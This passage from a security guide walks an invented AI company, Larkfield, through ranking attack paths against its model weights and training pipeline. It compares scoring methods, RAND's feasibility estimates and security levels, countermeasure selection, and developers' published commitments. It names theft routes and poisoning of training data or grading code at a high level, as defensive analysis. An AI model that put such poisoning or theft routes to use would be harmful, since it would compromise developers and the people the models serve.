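The team can also use the record to review all its removals together. If it removed several paths because of the same control, it should test that control first.

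### From twelve paths to nine

Larkfield removes three of its twelve paths. It also rejects an unnumbered suggestion from the catalogues, flooding the serving regions with requests, and records that decision in the same way.

| Path | Reason | Evidence | Owner | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2. Poisoned contractor examples | Missing prerequisite | The contract has ended, and no contractor account remains | Head of fine-tuning | Any plan to fine-tune on examples from outside the company |
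| P11. Stolen serving login | Duplicate of P5, the stolen login | Same adversaries, first step and loss | Security lead | A separate login system for serving staff |
| P12. Distillation | Out of scope | The rival receives replies, not files | Head of customer accounts | A method that recovers most of the weights from replies |
| Flooding the service | Out of scope | It leads only to an outage | Head of serving | Evidence that an outage would switch off a control on the weights |

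The team can eliminate P2 because Larkfield recently dropped the contracting firm and replaced its model with a release fine-tuned only on examples that its own employees wrote. Ending the contract alone would not have been enough, because customers would still be using a model that had learned from the contractors' examples. But an employee can poison an example as easily as a contractor could, so the team widens P3, altered grading code, to include examples written by staff.

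P11 duplicates P5 only because the team rewrote P5 to cover it. P5 now lists both routes the weights could take, through the cluster's gateway and out of a serving region, each with its own prerequisites. It also takes over P11's assumption A9, that no serving engineer can change the outgoing limit. If the team had deleted P11 without rewriting P5, the analysis would have omitted the route that avoids the gateway.

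Removing distillation (P12) is the most debatable choice, because the attack is entirely plausible and could be expensive for Larkfield. Larkfield removes it because this analysis covers only the theft of its files and undetected changes to its model, and distillation involves neither. The head of customer accounts takes over P12 as an unresolved problem, since the main defence is checking customers.

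The team nearly removes a fourth path, P10, but keeps it because Larkfield has never tested assumption A1, that the memory of its serving machines is private, and because the adversaries on P10 include people working for a state. The team had considered removing P10 because the cloud provider's contract and security audits both support A1. P10 goes on to scoring with P1 and P3 to P9.

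## Scoring and ranking the remaining risks

Larkfield now has to rank its nine remaining attack paths. Most security teams do this with scores. The common scoring methods come from different fields and serve different purposes, and two of them can easily rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders.

### The common scoring methods

| Method | Purpose | How analysts get the result |
|---|---|---|
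| Likelihood-by-impact matrix | Quick comparison of risks of any kind | Grade likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, then multiply the grades or look the pair up in a coloured grid |
| TARA | Ranking attacks on defence systems | Take a weighted average of several factors, each graded from 1 to 5 |
| DREAD | Ranking threats while software is being designed | Average the grades for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability |
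| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Describing the severity of one software flaw in terms that everyone shares | Combine fixed values for ease of attack and for harm into a score from 0 to 10 |
| AIVSS, from the software security non-profit OWASP | Rating flaws in AI agents | Combine a CVSS score with a score for the agent's traits |
| ISO/SAE 21434 method | Rating attacks on road vehicles | Add up points for the effort an attack takes, turn the total into a feasibility grade, then combine that with impact |
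| FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) | Business decisions about security spending and insurance | Multiply the number of losses expected per year by the money lost each time |

The matrix is the simplest of these. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used one for their chatbot and rated weight poisoning as a low risk. Analysts can also chain matrices together. DACCA, an earlier MITRE method, uses one matrix to combine an attack's appeal to the adversary with its chance of success, and a second to combine that result with impact. Wynn and colleagues object that this fixes the criteria in advance, whereas users of TARA can add criteria or change how much each one counts.

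TARA's score works as a weighted average:

score = (weight₁ × grade₁ + weight₂ × grade₂ + …) ÷ (weight₁ + weight₂ + …)

Some factors, such as impact, raise the score, while others, such as the sophistication an attack requires, lower it. The default list also includes the cost of restoring the system, how long it is out of use and the chance of identifying the attacker. Wynn and colleagues call scores of 4.0 to 5.0 serious, 2.5 to 3.9 moderate and 1.0 to 2.4 minimal. In their worked example, the 17 attacks left after elimination scored between 2.5 and 4.3, and 14 were moderate. Averages of several grades tend to bunch in the middle, so the bands distinguish between attacks less than they seem to.

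DREAD comes from Microsoft. Its users grade each factor low, medium or high, convert the grades to numbers to calculate the score, then convert the score back to low, medium or high. It suits Larkfield badly because the fourth factor is affected users. A thief who copies the weights does not directly affect any customers, so the theft would score lower for a reason unrelated to the size of the loss.

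CVSS has a similar problem. In version 3.1, a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without a password or a victim's help scores 7.5 if it only exposes all the data on a machine, and 9.8 if it also lets the attacker change the data and shut the machine down. The 7.5 is the same whether the machine holds trivial files or the weights of a frontier model. An optional adjustment for data that an organisation particularly needs to keep secret would raise it to 9.3, but few people who quote CVSS scores make the adjustment. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a table of combinations that experts had ranked. Neither version can score P6, the trusted insider, because an administrator who misuses her own permissions does not need a software flaw.

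AIVSS is still in development. Under a 2025 draft, analysts gave an agent up to one point for each of ten traits, such as autonomy and memory, averaged the total with the flaw's CVSS score, and reduced the result slightly if nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw. Because of the averaging, a flaw that scores 9.8 in ordinary software would score at most 6.9 in an agent with four points, although the agent's traits can hardly make it less severe.

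The ISO/SAE 21434 method is the only one in the table that breaks an attack's difficulty down into kinds of effort. One of its options gives points for the time the attack takes and for the attackers' expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The standard suggests 19 points for an attack that takes more than six months and 8 for one that needs experts from several fields. A total of 25 or more means "very low" feasibility. This scoring is reasonable for car thieves, but a standard operation by a foreign intelligence service (OC4) can involve 100 people for a year. Larkfield would rate such an operation as barely feasible because it takes so much effort, even though that effort makes it dangerous.

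### RAND's feasibility estimates

None of these methods tells a team how likely an attack is to work. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft is the nearest thing to a published answer. It has a score from 1 to 5 for each of its 38 attack vectors at each of the five levels of adversary. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are three of the rows that RAND published:

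| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment that the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Breaking hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND asked its experts for estimates on this scale, showed them draft scores to correct, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND overruled experts only when known cases contradicted their claims, for example if an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

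Each percentage is the chance that one operation succeeds at one step towards the weights, which may be far short of stealing them. The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would be willing to take that step. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only widely available protections, but where a vector defeats a particular defence, such as hardware protection, they assumed that defence was present too. Each score is for the most capable actor in its category.

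A 5 for social engineering therefore does not mean that a criminal group has an 80 per cent chance of getting Larkfield's weights. If a theft took three independent steps, each with a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, the whole theft would succeed 22 to 51 per cent of the time, and that estimate would apply to the average company, not to Larkfield.

The lowest band is the least informative. RAND treats a score of 1 as infeasible when deciding which protections a company needs, but the band covers chances of up to 20 per cent, so a one-in-six chance gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. RAND also says that eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, but its table shows nine.

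Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score may therefore have gone unchallenged because everyone accepted it or because hardly anyone looked at it. Opinions varied little on ordinary computer intrusion but widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Most experts agreed that nobody knew the right scores for AI-specific attacks. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state operations at OC4 and OC5, so a company assessing the threat from states has less expert agreement to rely on.

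The scores may be too low, both because they are old and because, as many of the national security experts told RAND, the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Larkfield should not mix these scores with the ones in RAND's 2026 study of know-how. The RAND scores were converted from yes-or-no ratings, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them in another chapter as direct ratings from 1 to 5. A high converted score may show how many experts thought an attack feasible rather than how often it would work.

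### How one factor can reverse a ranking

Suppose Larkfield scores attacks by giving equal weight to impact, difficulty of detection and required sophistication. Since needing more sophistication should lower an attack's score, the team counts that factor as 6 minus its grade. It compares stolen credentials, as in P5, with a hardware implant, such as the malicious firmware in P7.

| Attack | Impact | Difficulty of detection | Required sophistication | Score with all three factors | Score without sophistication |
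|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 5 | 3 | 2 | (5 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.0 | (5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.0 |
| Hardware implant | 5 | 5 | 5 | (5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.67 | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5.0 |

With all three factors, stolen credentials are the greater risk, and the implant scores only moderate on TARA's scale. The third factor lowers the implant's score because few adversaries can build one. But the attack is no less feasible for an adversary who already has the skill, so the team should drop the factor for that adversary, which gives the implant the highest possible score.

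The team can reverse the order without dropping the sophistication factor completely. If the other two factors keep a weight of 1 and sophistication has a weight of *w*, the two attacks tie when 8 + 4*w* = 10 + *w*, which gives *w* = 2/3. Any lower weight puts the implant first, and Larkfield would struggle to defend choosing between 0.6 and 0.7 as more than a matter of taste.

Wynn and colleagues explain that their default model assumes an attack is less likely if it requires sophistication, and they advise changing the model to suit a particular adversary. In their worked example, they gave the adversary's skills and resources a weight of zero.

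There is a reasonable argument for keeping the factor even against a state, but it holds only while the state has an easier way in. In MORDA, a method made for the US National Security Agency, analysts assume that an adversary wants the greatest impact at the lowest cost. An intelligence service that can get in with a stolen password has little reason to use up an expensive implant. If Larkfield used the first ranking, spent its budget on securing logins and left its firmware unchecked, it would give the service a reason to switch to the implant.

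### Objections to scores and matrices

Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against the matrix in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks fall into the same box. He also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe losses are rare and mild ones are common.

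His example is a grid of four boxes, with likelihood and impact each running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Suppose that every risk's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its impact. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 falls in a "medium" box because its likelihood is above 0.5, but its expected loss (likelihood times impact) is 0.065. A risk with 0.375 for both falls in the "low" box, although its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as much. Here, every risk in the low box has a larger expected loss than every risk in a medium one, so a team that used the boxes to choose between a medium risk and a low one would always choose the smaller risk.

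Real risks do not lie on a neat line, and a matrix can still separate a trivial risk from a grave one. Cox concluded that matrices need caution and a careful explanation of the judgements in them, but he did not tell people to abandon them. Larkfield has more reason for caution than most companies, because weight theft is the kind of rare and severe loss that the matrix in the example handles badly.

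Multiplying grades causes a separate problem. A grade of 4 is higher than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose each step on both scales means a tenfold increase, so that likelihood runs from 0.01 per cent (grade 1) to certainty (grade 5), and impact from $100,000 to $1 billion. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has an expected loss of $100,000. One with likelihood 3 and impact 2 has an expected loss of $10,000. Multiplying the grades gives 5 for the first and 6 for the second, which ranks the smaller risk higher. Adding them gives 6 and 5, the correct order, because each step on either scale multiplies the expected loss by ten. Arithmetic on grades can therefore work, but only if the team first decides what percentage or amount of money each grade represents, and it might as well use those figures directly.

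Disagreement between assessors is harder to fix. Wynn and colleagues suggest using several assessors to even out their biases. This helps if the differences are random, but an average can hide a disagreement the team should settle. If one engineer grades P10's difficulty of detection at 5 and another at 1, the average of 3 represents neither view, and one of them probably knows something about the cloud provider's logs that the other does not.

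A score can also be consistent and still predict the wrong thing. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS, compared scores for about 139,000 published flaws with attacks seen over 30 days in October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit about 2.8 per cent of all the flaws and 4.0 per cent of those with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Fixing every flaw that scored 7 or more would have dealt with 82 per cent of the exploited ones, but it would have meant fixing more than half of the list. FIRST also runs a system that predicts exploitation directly. Fixing only the flaws that this system gave at least a 10 per cent chance of being exploited would have dealt with 63 per cent of the exploited ones, with about a twentieth as many fixes.

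FIRST presents the basic CVSS score as a measure of severity, not risk, so much of the fault lies with companies that treat it as a forecast. *A threat-intelligence driven methodology to incorporate uncertainty in cyber risk analysis* (Dekker and Alevizos, 2023) argues that methods that start from known vulnerabilities take little account of how attackers behave. Many of these methods are based on CVSS. FIRST's predictions do take account of attackers' behaviour, but they cover published flaws that many attackers use, so they don't help with a flaw that only one intelligence service knows about.

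The last objection applies even to estimates in money. Suppose one path has a 10 per cent yearly chance of costing Larkfield $20 million and another has a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of costing it $1 billion. Both have an expected loss of $2 million a year, but if Larkfield has $400 million in reserve, only the second could bankrupt it. The team can address this by also reporting the chance of a loss above some limit, such as the company's reserves. Harm to other people is harder to handle. If a thief used the weights to attack hospitals, most of the damage would not appear in Larkfield's accounts, so the team records harm to others separately and does not let a low dollar loss to Larkfield offset it.

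### Ranges and expert judgement

Dekker and Alevizos distinguish risk, where someone can estimate the likelihood and impact of an event, from uncertainty, where nobody knows the probability distributions. Weight theft is close to uncertainty. They note that quantitative methods can be more precise but handle factors such as the quality of staff training poorly, while qualitative methods capture context but are hard to compare. Estimating a range is a practical compromise because it lets a team use numbers without claiming to know them exactly.

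FAIR works well with ranges. Analysts estimate how often an adversary will attempt an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss if it does. Here are invented figures for criminals using P5 and foreign intelligence services using P7. The team is 90 per cent sure that each range contains the true value.

| | P5, criminal groups | P7, foreign intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 to 20 | 0.1 to 1 |
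| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.05% to 1% | 1% to 20% |
| Loss from one success | $50 million to $1 billion | $100 million to $2 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $0.3 million to $35 million | $0.6 million to $70 million |

Multiplying the three lowest values for P5 gives $50,000 a year, and multiplying the three highest gives $200 million. All three values are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so analysts usually run a simulation that draws a value from each range thousands of times. The last row is based on independent values with lognormal distributions, which are symmetric around the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

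P7's central estimate is about $6 million a year and P5's is about $3 million, but their ranges overlap so much that P7 is the larger risk in only about 63 per cent of draws. A table of central estimates alone would hide this overlap. The ranking is too uncertain to justify Larkfield leaving P5 for later.

Ranges are only as good as the people who supply them, so the team collects them by structured elicitation, a set of procedures for getting usable estimates from experts:

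1. **Define the event.** "Someone steals a login" is too vague. "In the next twelve months, a criminal group uses a stolen login to copy a complete set of finished weights" is something that will either happen or not.
2. **Estimate alone.** Each assessor privately writes down a low value, a high value, a best guess and the reasons for them. If they talked first, most would drift towards whoever was most senior or most confident.
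3. **Compare reasons.** The assessors see one another's figures without names and discuss why they differ.
4. **Revise alone.** Each assessor changes the estimate or leaves it as it was. The team takes the median and records the spread.

RAND's process in 2024 had some of these features, particularly the repeated rounds. Larkfield can also check its assessors by asking them for 90 per cent ranges on 20 questions that it can answer from its own records, such as how many employees clicked on the last test phishing email. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. People are usually overconfident, and an assessor with only 12 correct ranges is making them much too narrow. The team can widen that assessor's ranges or give them less weight.

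Someone who does well on phishing questions may still judge a firmware attack badly, because hardly any assessor has ever seen one. A group can also share a blind spot, so that its members agree closely but are all wrong. Elicitation produces more honest estimates that are easier to challenge, but the team still lacks a record of past thefts to check them against.

### Scoring the nine paths

Estimating ranges for all nine paths would take weeks, so Larkfield first ranks them with the three factors from the earlier example. It scores each path once for OC3 (criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders acting alone) and once for OC4 (foreign intelligence services), leaving out sophistication for OC4. The register originally listed only intelligence services under P7, but the team adds criminal groups because RAND's experts gave OC3 a 4 for compromising an organisation's services and equipment.

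The team gives an impact of 5 to the theft of usable weights, 3 to an alteration that Larkfield could reverse and 2 to the theft of the fine-tuning data and graders.

| Path | Impact | Difficulty of detection | Required sophistication | OC3 score | OC3 rank | OC4 score | OC4 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1. Poisoned public documents | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.33 | Joint 7th | 4.0 | Joint 5th |
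| P3. Altered grading code or staff examples | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 | Joint 5th | 3.5 | 8th |
| P4. Malicious software package | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 9th | 3.0 | 9th |
| P5. Stolen login | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.0 | Joint 3rd | 4.0 | Joint 5th |
| P6. Trusted insider | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.67 | 1st | 4.5 | Joint 3rd |
| P7. Malicious firmware | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 | Joint 5th | 5.0 | Joint 1st |
| P8. Less protected copy | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.33 | 2nd | 4.5 | Joint 3rd |
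| P9. Flaw in the serving software | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | Joint 7th | 4.0 | Joint 5th |
| P10. Access beneath the software | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.0 | Joint 3rd | 5.0 | Joint 1st |

Leaving out a factor changes the scoring model, so only the ranks are comparable between the two lists. P5 scores 4.0 in both, but this does not mean criminals and spies are equally likely to steal a login.

The nine paths make 36 pairs. The same path ranks higher in both lists in 22 pairs, the order reverses in seven, and the paths tie in at least one list in the other seven. Three of the reversals occur because P7 moves ahead of P5, P6 and P8 when the adversary is a state. P6, P8 and P10 are in the top four of both lists, and P4 is last in both.

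The team then tests how much these results depend on its grades. Changing one grade by one step moves a score by 0.33 in the OC3 list and 0.5 in the OC4 list, which is enough to change many of the ranks. But no such change moves P6, P8 or P10 below joint fourth in either list, and P4 stays last or joint last. The order within the top four is much less stable, so Larkfield treats those paths as a group.

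P7 and P10 tie for first place against a state, partly because the OC4 score measures only how bad an attack would be and how hard it would be to detect, not how likely it is to succeed. RAND's estimates suggest that P7 is more likely to succeed. They put OC4's chance of compromising services and equipment, the closest match to P7, at more than 80 per cent, but its chance of breaking hardware protection, which P10 may require, at only 20 to 40 per cent. This comparison is somewhat skewed towards P7 looking more likely, because the experts assumed that the hardware protection existed but that the company's defences were otherwise ordinary. P10 may also be easier than the lower figure suggests, since a cloud administrator might not have to break the hardware protection. The team ranks P7 first but keeps P10 in the group.

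P4 ranked last because the team had assumed, without checking, that the malicious package could reach only fine-tuning data and graders, and so gave it an impact of 2. The nightly export of permissions shows that some training jobs can also read checkpoints, because a run has to resume from one after a machine fails. The team raises the impact to 5 and lowers the difficulty of detection to 3, since terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed than 400 megabytes of conversations. P4 now scores 3.67 for OC3 and 4.0 for OC4, which puts it joint fifth in both lists.

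## Choosing countermeasures and setting a security level

Larkfield's ranking shows which attack paths matter most, but not how to counter them. With TARA, Larkfield can choose countermeasures for each path and compare their costs. RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) are predefined sets of protections, each meant to withstand one class of adversary. Larkfield uses both methods because each exposes a weakness in the other.

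### TARA's selection step

Analysts draw up a table with countermeasures down the side and attacks across the top. In each cell they record whether the measure prevents the attack, limits it or has no effect. Wynn counts a measure as preventive if it works up to the point where the attacker exploits a weakness, and as limiting if it works after that, to contain the damage or help with recovery.

A measure's utility is the sum of the scores for its effects. In Wynn's example, preventing an attack scores 3 and limiting one scores 2, so a measure that prevents one attack and limits another has a utility of 5, while one that limits both has a utility of 4. The two measures would tie if preventing and limiting had equal weights. The analysts then divide utility by cost. Without a dollar figure, they grade the lifetime cost from very low to very high and convert the grades to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5,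 or to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 if they want to favour cheap measures.

A selection rule then sets the minimum protection for every attack. For medium assurance, Wynn requires three measures per attack, including at least one that prevents it and one that limits it. For high assurance, he requires five, with at least two of each kind. If the measures for an attack don't meet the minimum, it has a coverage gap. In his worked example, the chosen measures had a total cost score of 19 but left one attack with fewer than three measures, so the team would choose another from the catalogue.

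Larkfield applies the medium rule to the five paths that ranked in the top four against either criminals or spies: P5 (stolen login), P6 (trusted insider), P7 (malicious firmware), P8 (less protected copy) and P10 (access beneath the software). Its three invariants do little for these paths, so the team considers eight new measures:

| Measure | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P10 | Utility | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
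| Hardware security keys for every login | Prevents | – | – | – | – | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Fewer copies of the weights and fewer people who can read them | Prevents | – | – | Prevents | – | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Two people approve any change to permissions or the gateway | Prevents | Prevents | – | – | – | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Hardware cap on traffic leaving the training cluster | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |
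| Instant alerts, and a log that administrators cannot edit | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | – | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Encrypted disks, disk counts and searches at the exits | – | Prevents | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Firmware tests before new hardware goes into use | – | – | Prevents | – | – | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Confidential computing in the serving regions | – | – | – | – | Prevents | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

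If Larkfield has 13 points to spend and buys measures in order of their ratio of utility to cost, it gets the first six, which provide 85 per cent of the total utility for 62 per cent of the total cost. But it has spent nothing on P10 and has nothing to keep malicious firmware out of its machines. Paths P7 and P10 tied for first place when scored for a foreign intelligence service.

This happens because the ratio is higher for measures that help a little with many paths. Firmware tests and confidential computing each deal with one difficult path, so they rank last however serious that path is. Multiplying each effect by the path's risk score barely helps, because the scores against a state all lie between 4 and 5. Security keys would still have a ratio 3.2 times that of confidential computing, down from four times.

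Applying the selection rule does reveal that P10 has no measures and that P7 has two limiting measures but no preventive ones. Wynn also lets a team set higher minimums for riskier attacks, and Larkfield could do so for P7 and P10.

However, the rule counts measures without accounting for how effective they are or whether they would fail together. Wynn does not assume that all the measures against an attack are equally effective, and he concedes that engineers cannot readily confirm an effect by inspection or testing, especially while a system is still in development. Larkfield's traffic cap and its alerts both depend on assumption A2, that all traffic leaves through one gateway. The table would look the same whether the measures failed independently or shared a fault, but the risk would differ. If three measures each fail 30 per cent of the time, all three fail together about 3 per cent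 of the time if their failures are independent, but 11 per cent of the time if a third of each measure's failures come from one shared fault that disables all three.

### RAND's five levels

A thief needs only one open path, and RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. This is the argument for adopting all the measures in a security level. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

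| Level | Adversary | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, hardware security keys for sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
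| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a security team that can find unknown flaws, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier, eight independent layers |

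RAND writes that systems at the first four security levels can "likely" thwart the adversaries each level is meant to stop. For SL5, it writes only that someone could plausibly claim this. It offers its lists of countermeasures as starting points, not as a compliance standard.

A security level does not depend on Larkfield's guesses about likelihood, and counting independent layers deals with the weakness in TARA's rule. But RAND generally placed a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose adversary had more than a 20 per cent chance of carrying it out, so a level can leave out protection against attacks that would succeed nearly one time in five. The levels also cover only theft, so a company could reach SL4 and still train its model on poisoned web pages (P1) or with an altered grader (P3).

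RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any adversary, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which contributed most to security, so a developer that cannot afford every measure at a level has little guidance on what to leave out.

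Larkfield is defending against OC4, so its target is SL4. The company is further from SL4 than its security lead had thought. Until the team counted the copies of the weights, Larkfield did not even meet the SL2 requirement to monitor them. RAND advises companies to complete one level before they invest in the next, except that they may have to start early on measures that take years.

### The draft standard for SL5

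Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. Their draft, version 0.1, contains 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The overlay quotes existing controls and adds what SL5 would need. The largest families cover communications (11 controls) and the supply chain (nine). Ten of the 43 controls contain little more than an instruction to follow another NIST guide.

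The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The network contains Weight Enclaves, sealed sections that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so researchers cannot type commands and experiment there as they do on Larkfield's cluster. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks.

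The draft does not say how low that cap should be. If a thief compressed the weights tenfold, to 0.2 TB, Larkfield would have to set the cap at about 0.27 GB a day to make the theft take two years. That is roughly 55 million tokens of text, which might be enough for a research team but not for a company's customers. The network has no public access anyway, so Larkfield could develop a model inside it but not sell access from it. RAND makes a similar exception in SL5 for models in commercial use and calls for more research on how to protect them.

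Most ordinary controls will come in later versions, which are to map SL5 onto the existing rules for classified defence systems. Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that a company cannot add quickly:

| Measure | Why it takes years |
|---|---|
| Shielded buildings without windows, entered through interlocking doors | Builders should put the shielding in during construction |
| AI chips that keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt the links between them and run only signed code | Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacture |
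| Five tiers of staff vetting, with unescorted access only for the top tier and always in pairs | A company needs investigators, monitoring systems and legal advice |
| Screening of all outside data for poison and hidden instructions | Nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled adversary |

The aim is to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That depends on several unanswered questions. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a state, in which case training a model across several sites could become impractical. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring of staff. The draft also does not settle how worthwhile it is for a company to certify its own buildings.

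Few developers need all this today. For ordinary data centres, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI hardware needs something different. It adds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely call for enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, such as radio emissions.

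### What companies promise and laws require

Most developers' published commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell which adversary they would stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies. Ten scored zero on whether they set a quantitative threshold for containment, meaning protection against theft of the model. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent because it ties its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels. That score is generous, since a level such as SL2 is a category and not a measurement, but the level does identify an adversary.

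| Company | Commitment on security | Score for stating the required protection in words |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels, with reasons for each | 75% |
| OpenAI | Detailed measures for models of "High" capability, none for "Critical" | 10% |
| Anthropic (version 2.2 of its policy) | Detailed measures for its second safety level, general aims for the third, no threshold for the fourth | Below 50% |

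G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest in that last column with 90 per cent, but SaferAI, which carried out the review, had helped write G42's policy. The review also covers only what companies have published, and they may do more or less than they promise. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, judged OpenAI's 2025 policy more harshly and found no commitment to any concrete security measure. He also objected that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not stop a criminal group or an insider, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

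The Anthropic entry is out of date. In February 2026 the company released version 3 of its policy, under which it would now pause development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the previous version, Anthropic already "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause.

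Under the law, companies mostly write their own security rules. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define a security goal that specifies which adversaries their protection should withstand. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, but the code does not require SL4 or any other RAND security level.

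California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague commitments that are hard to violate. At the federal level, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations, which private developers don't have to follow.

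Larkfield could therefore meet its legal duties at SL3, or perhaps below. Its reasons for choosing SL4 have to come from its own analysis.

### The dispute over cost

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research, hinder collaboration or change a company's culture. They were especially divided over limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. How disruptive a limit is depends partly on what the system does. Larkfield's training cluster has little reason to send out large files, but a service that produces video could hardly work under a tight cap.

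If only one company pays these costs, it may fall behind its competitors. Nevo agrees, and sees this as a reason for government action. He adds that developers bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a sabotaged model. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a war, it would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime.

People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether a countermeasure is worthwhile if they disagree about whose losses to count. In an invented example, Larkfield spends $2 billion a year on research and is considering a set of measures that would slow the work by 5 per cent, at a cost of $100 million a year. The measures would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5 to 2 per cent. If a theft would cost Larkfield $1 billion, the measures would save it an average of $30 million a year and would be a bad investment. If the theft would also do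 $5 billion of harm to other people, the total saving would average $180 million a year and the measures would be well worth having.

Nevo tries to avoid the conflict by proposing that the United States develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. He argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. This is true of research into better locks or chips, but less true of buildings, which take money and engineers that could be used elsewhere. He estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

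Researchers also disagree about how much of SL5 a company could achieve without a government. In 2024 RAND called the level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo thinks a suitable data centre is unlikely to exist without federal support, and wants the government to own it and run it with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. Thiergart and colleagues leave more room for private companies, but their draft repeatedly identifies needs that only a state can meet. A company cannot search government records when it vets staff, and only the government and its contractors can buy the encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for its most sensitive traffic.

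The case for state help is strongest for vetting, because Larkfield cannot buy a government's records or legal powers. The case for state ownership is weaker. If Larkfield's own government owned and guarded the building, it would have far more control over the weights, and the company would need to decide whether to keep excluding that government from its analysis of adversaries.

### Larkfield's measures and the remaining gap

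Larkfield buys all eight measures, for 21 points instead of 13:

- **Copies and readers.** The outside testing company and most researchers now use the model through software that does not release the file. The storage lead deletes leftover copies.
- **Traffic.** The training cluster can send out at most 10 GB a day. The finished weights would take 200 days to leave, or 20 if a thief compressed them tenfold. New releases travel to the serving regions on encrypted disks, which two people carry.
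- **Logs.** Alerts go to a team that does not manage the network. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, particularly for logs, and Larkfield keeps its logs in such a store.
- **Firmware.** Engineers test a sample of new devices before use, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for AI chips. A sample can miss a single altered device, so P7 remains a serious risk even though it now satisfies the rule.

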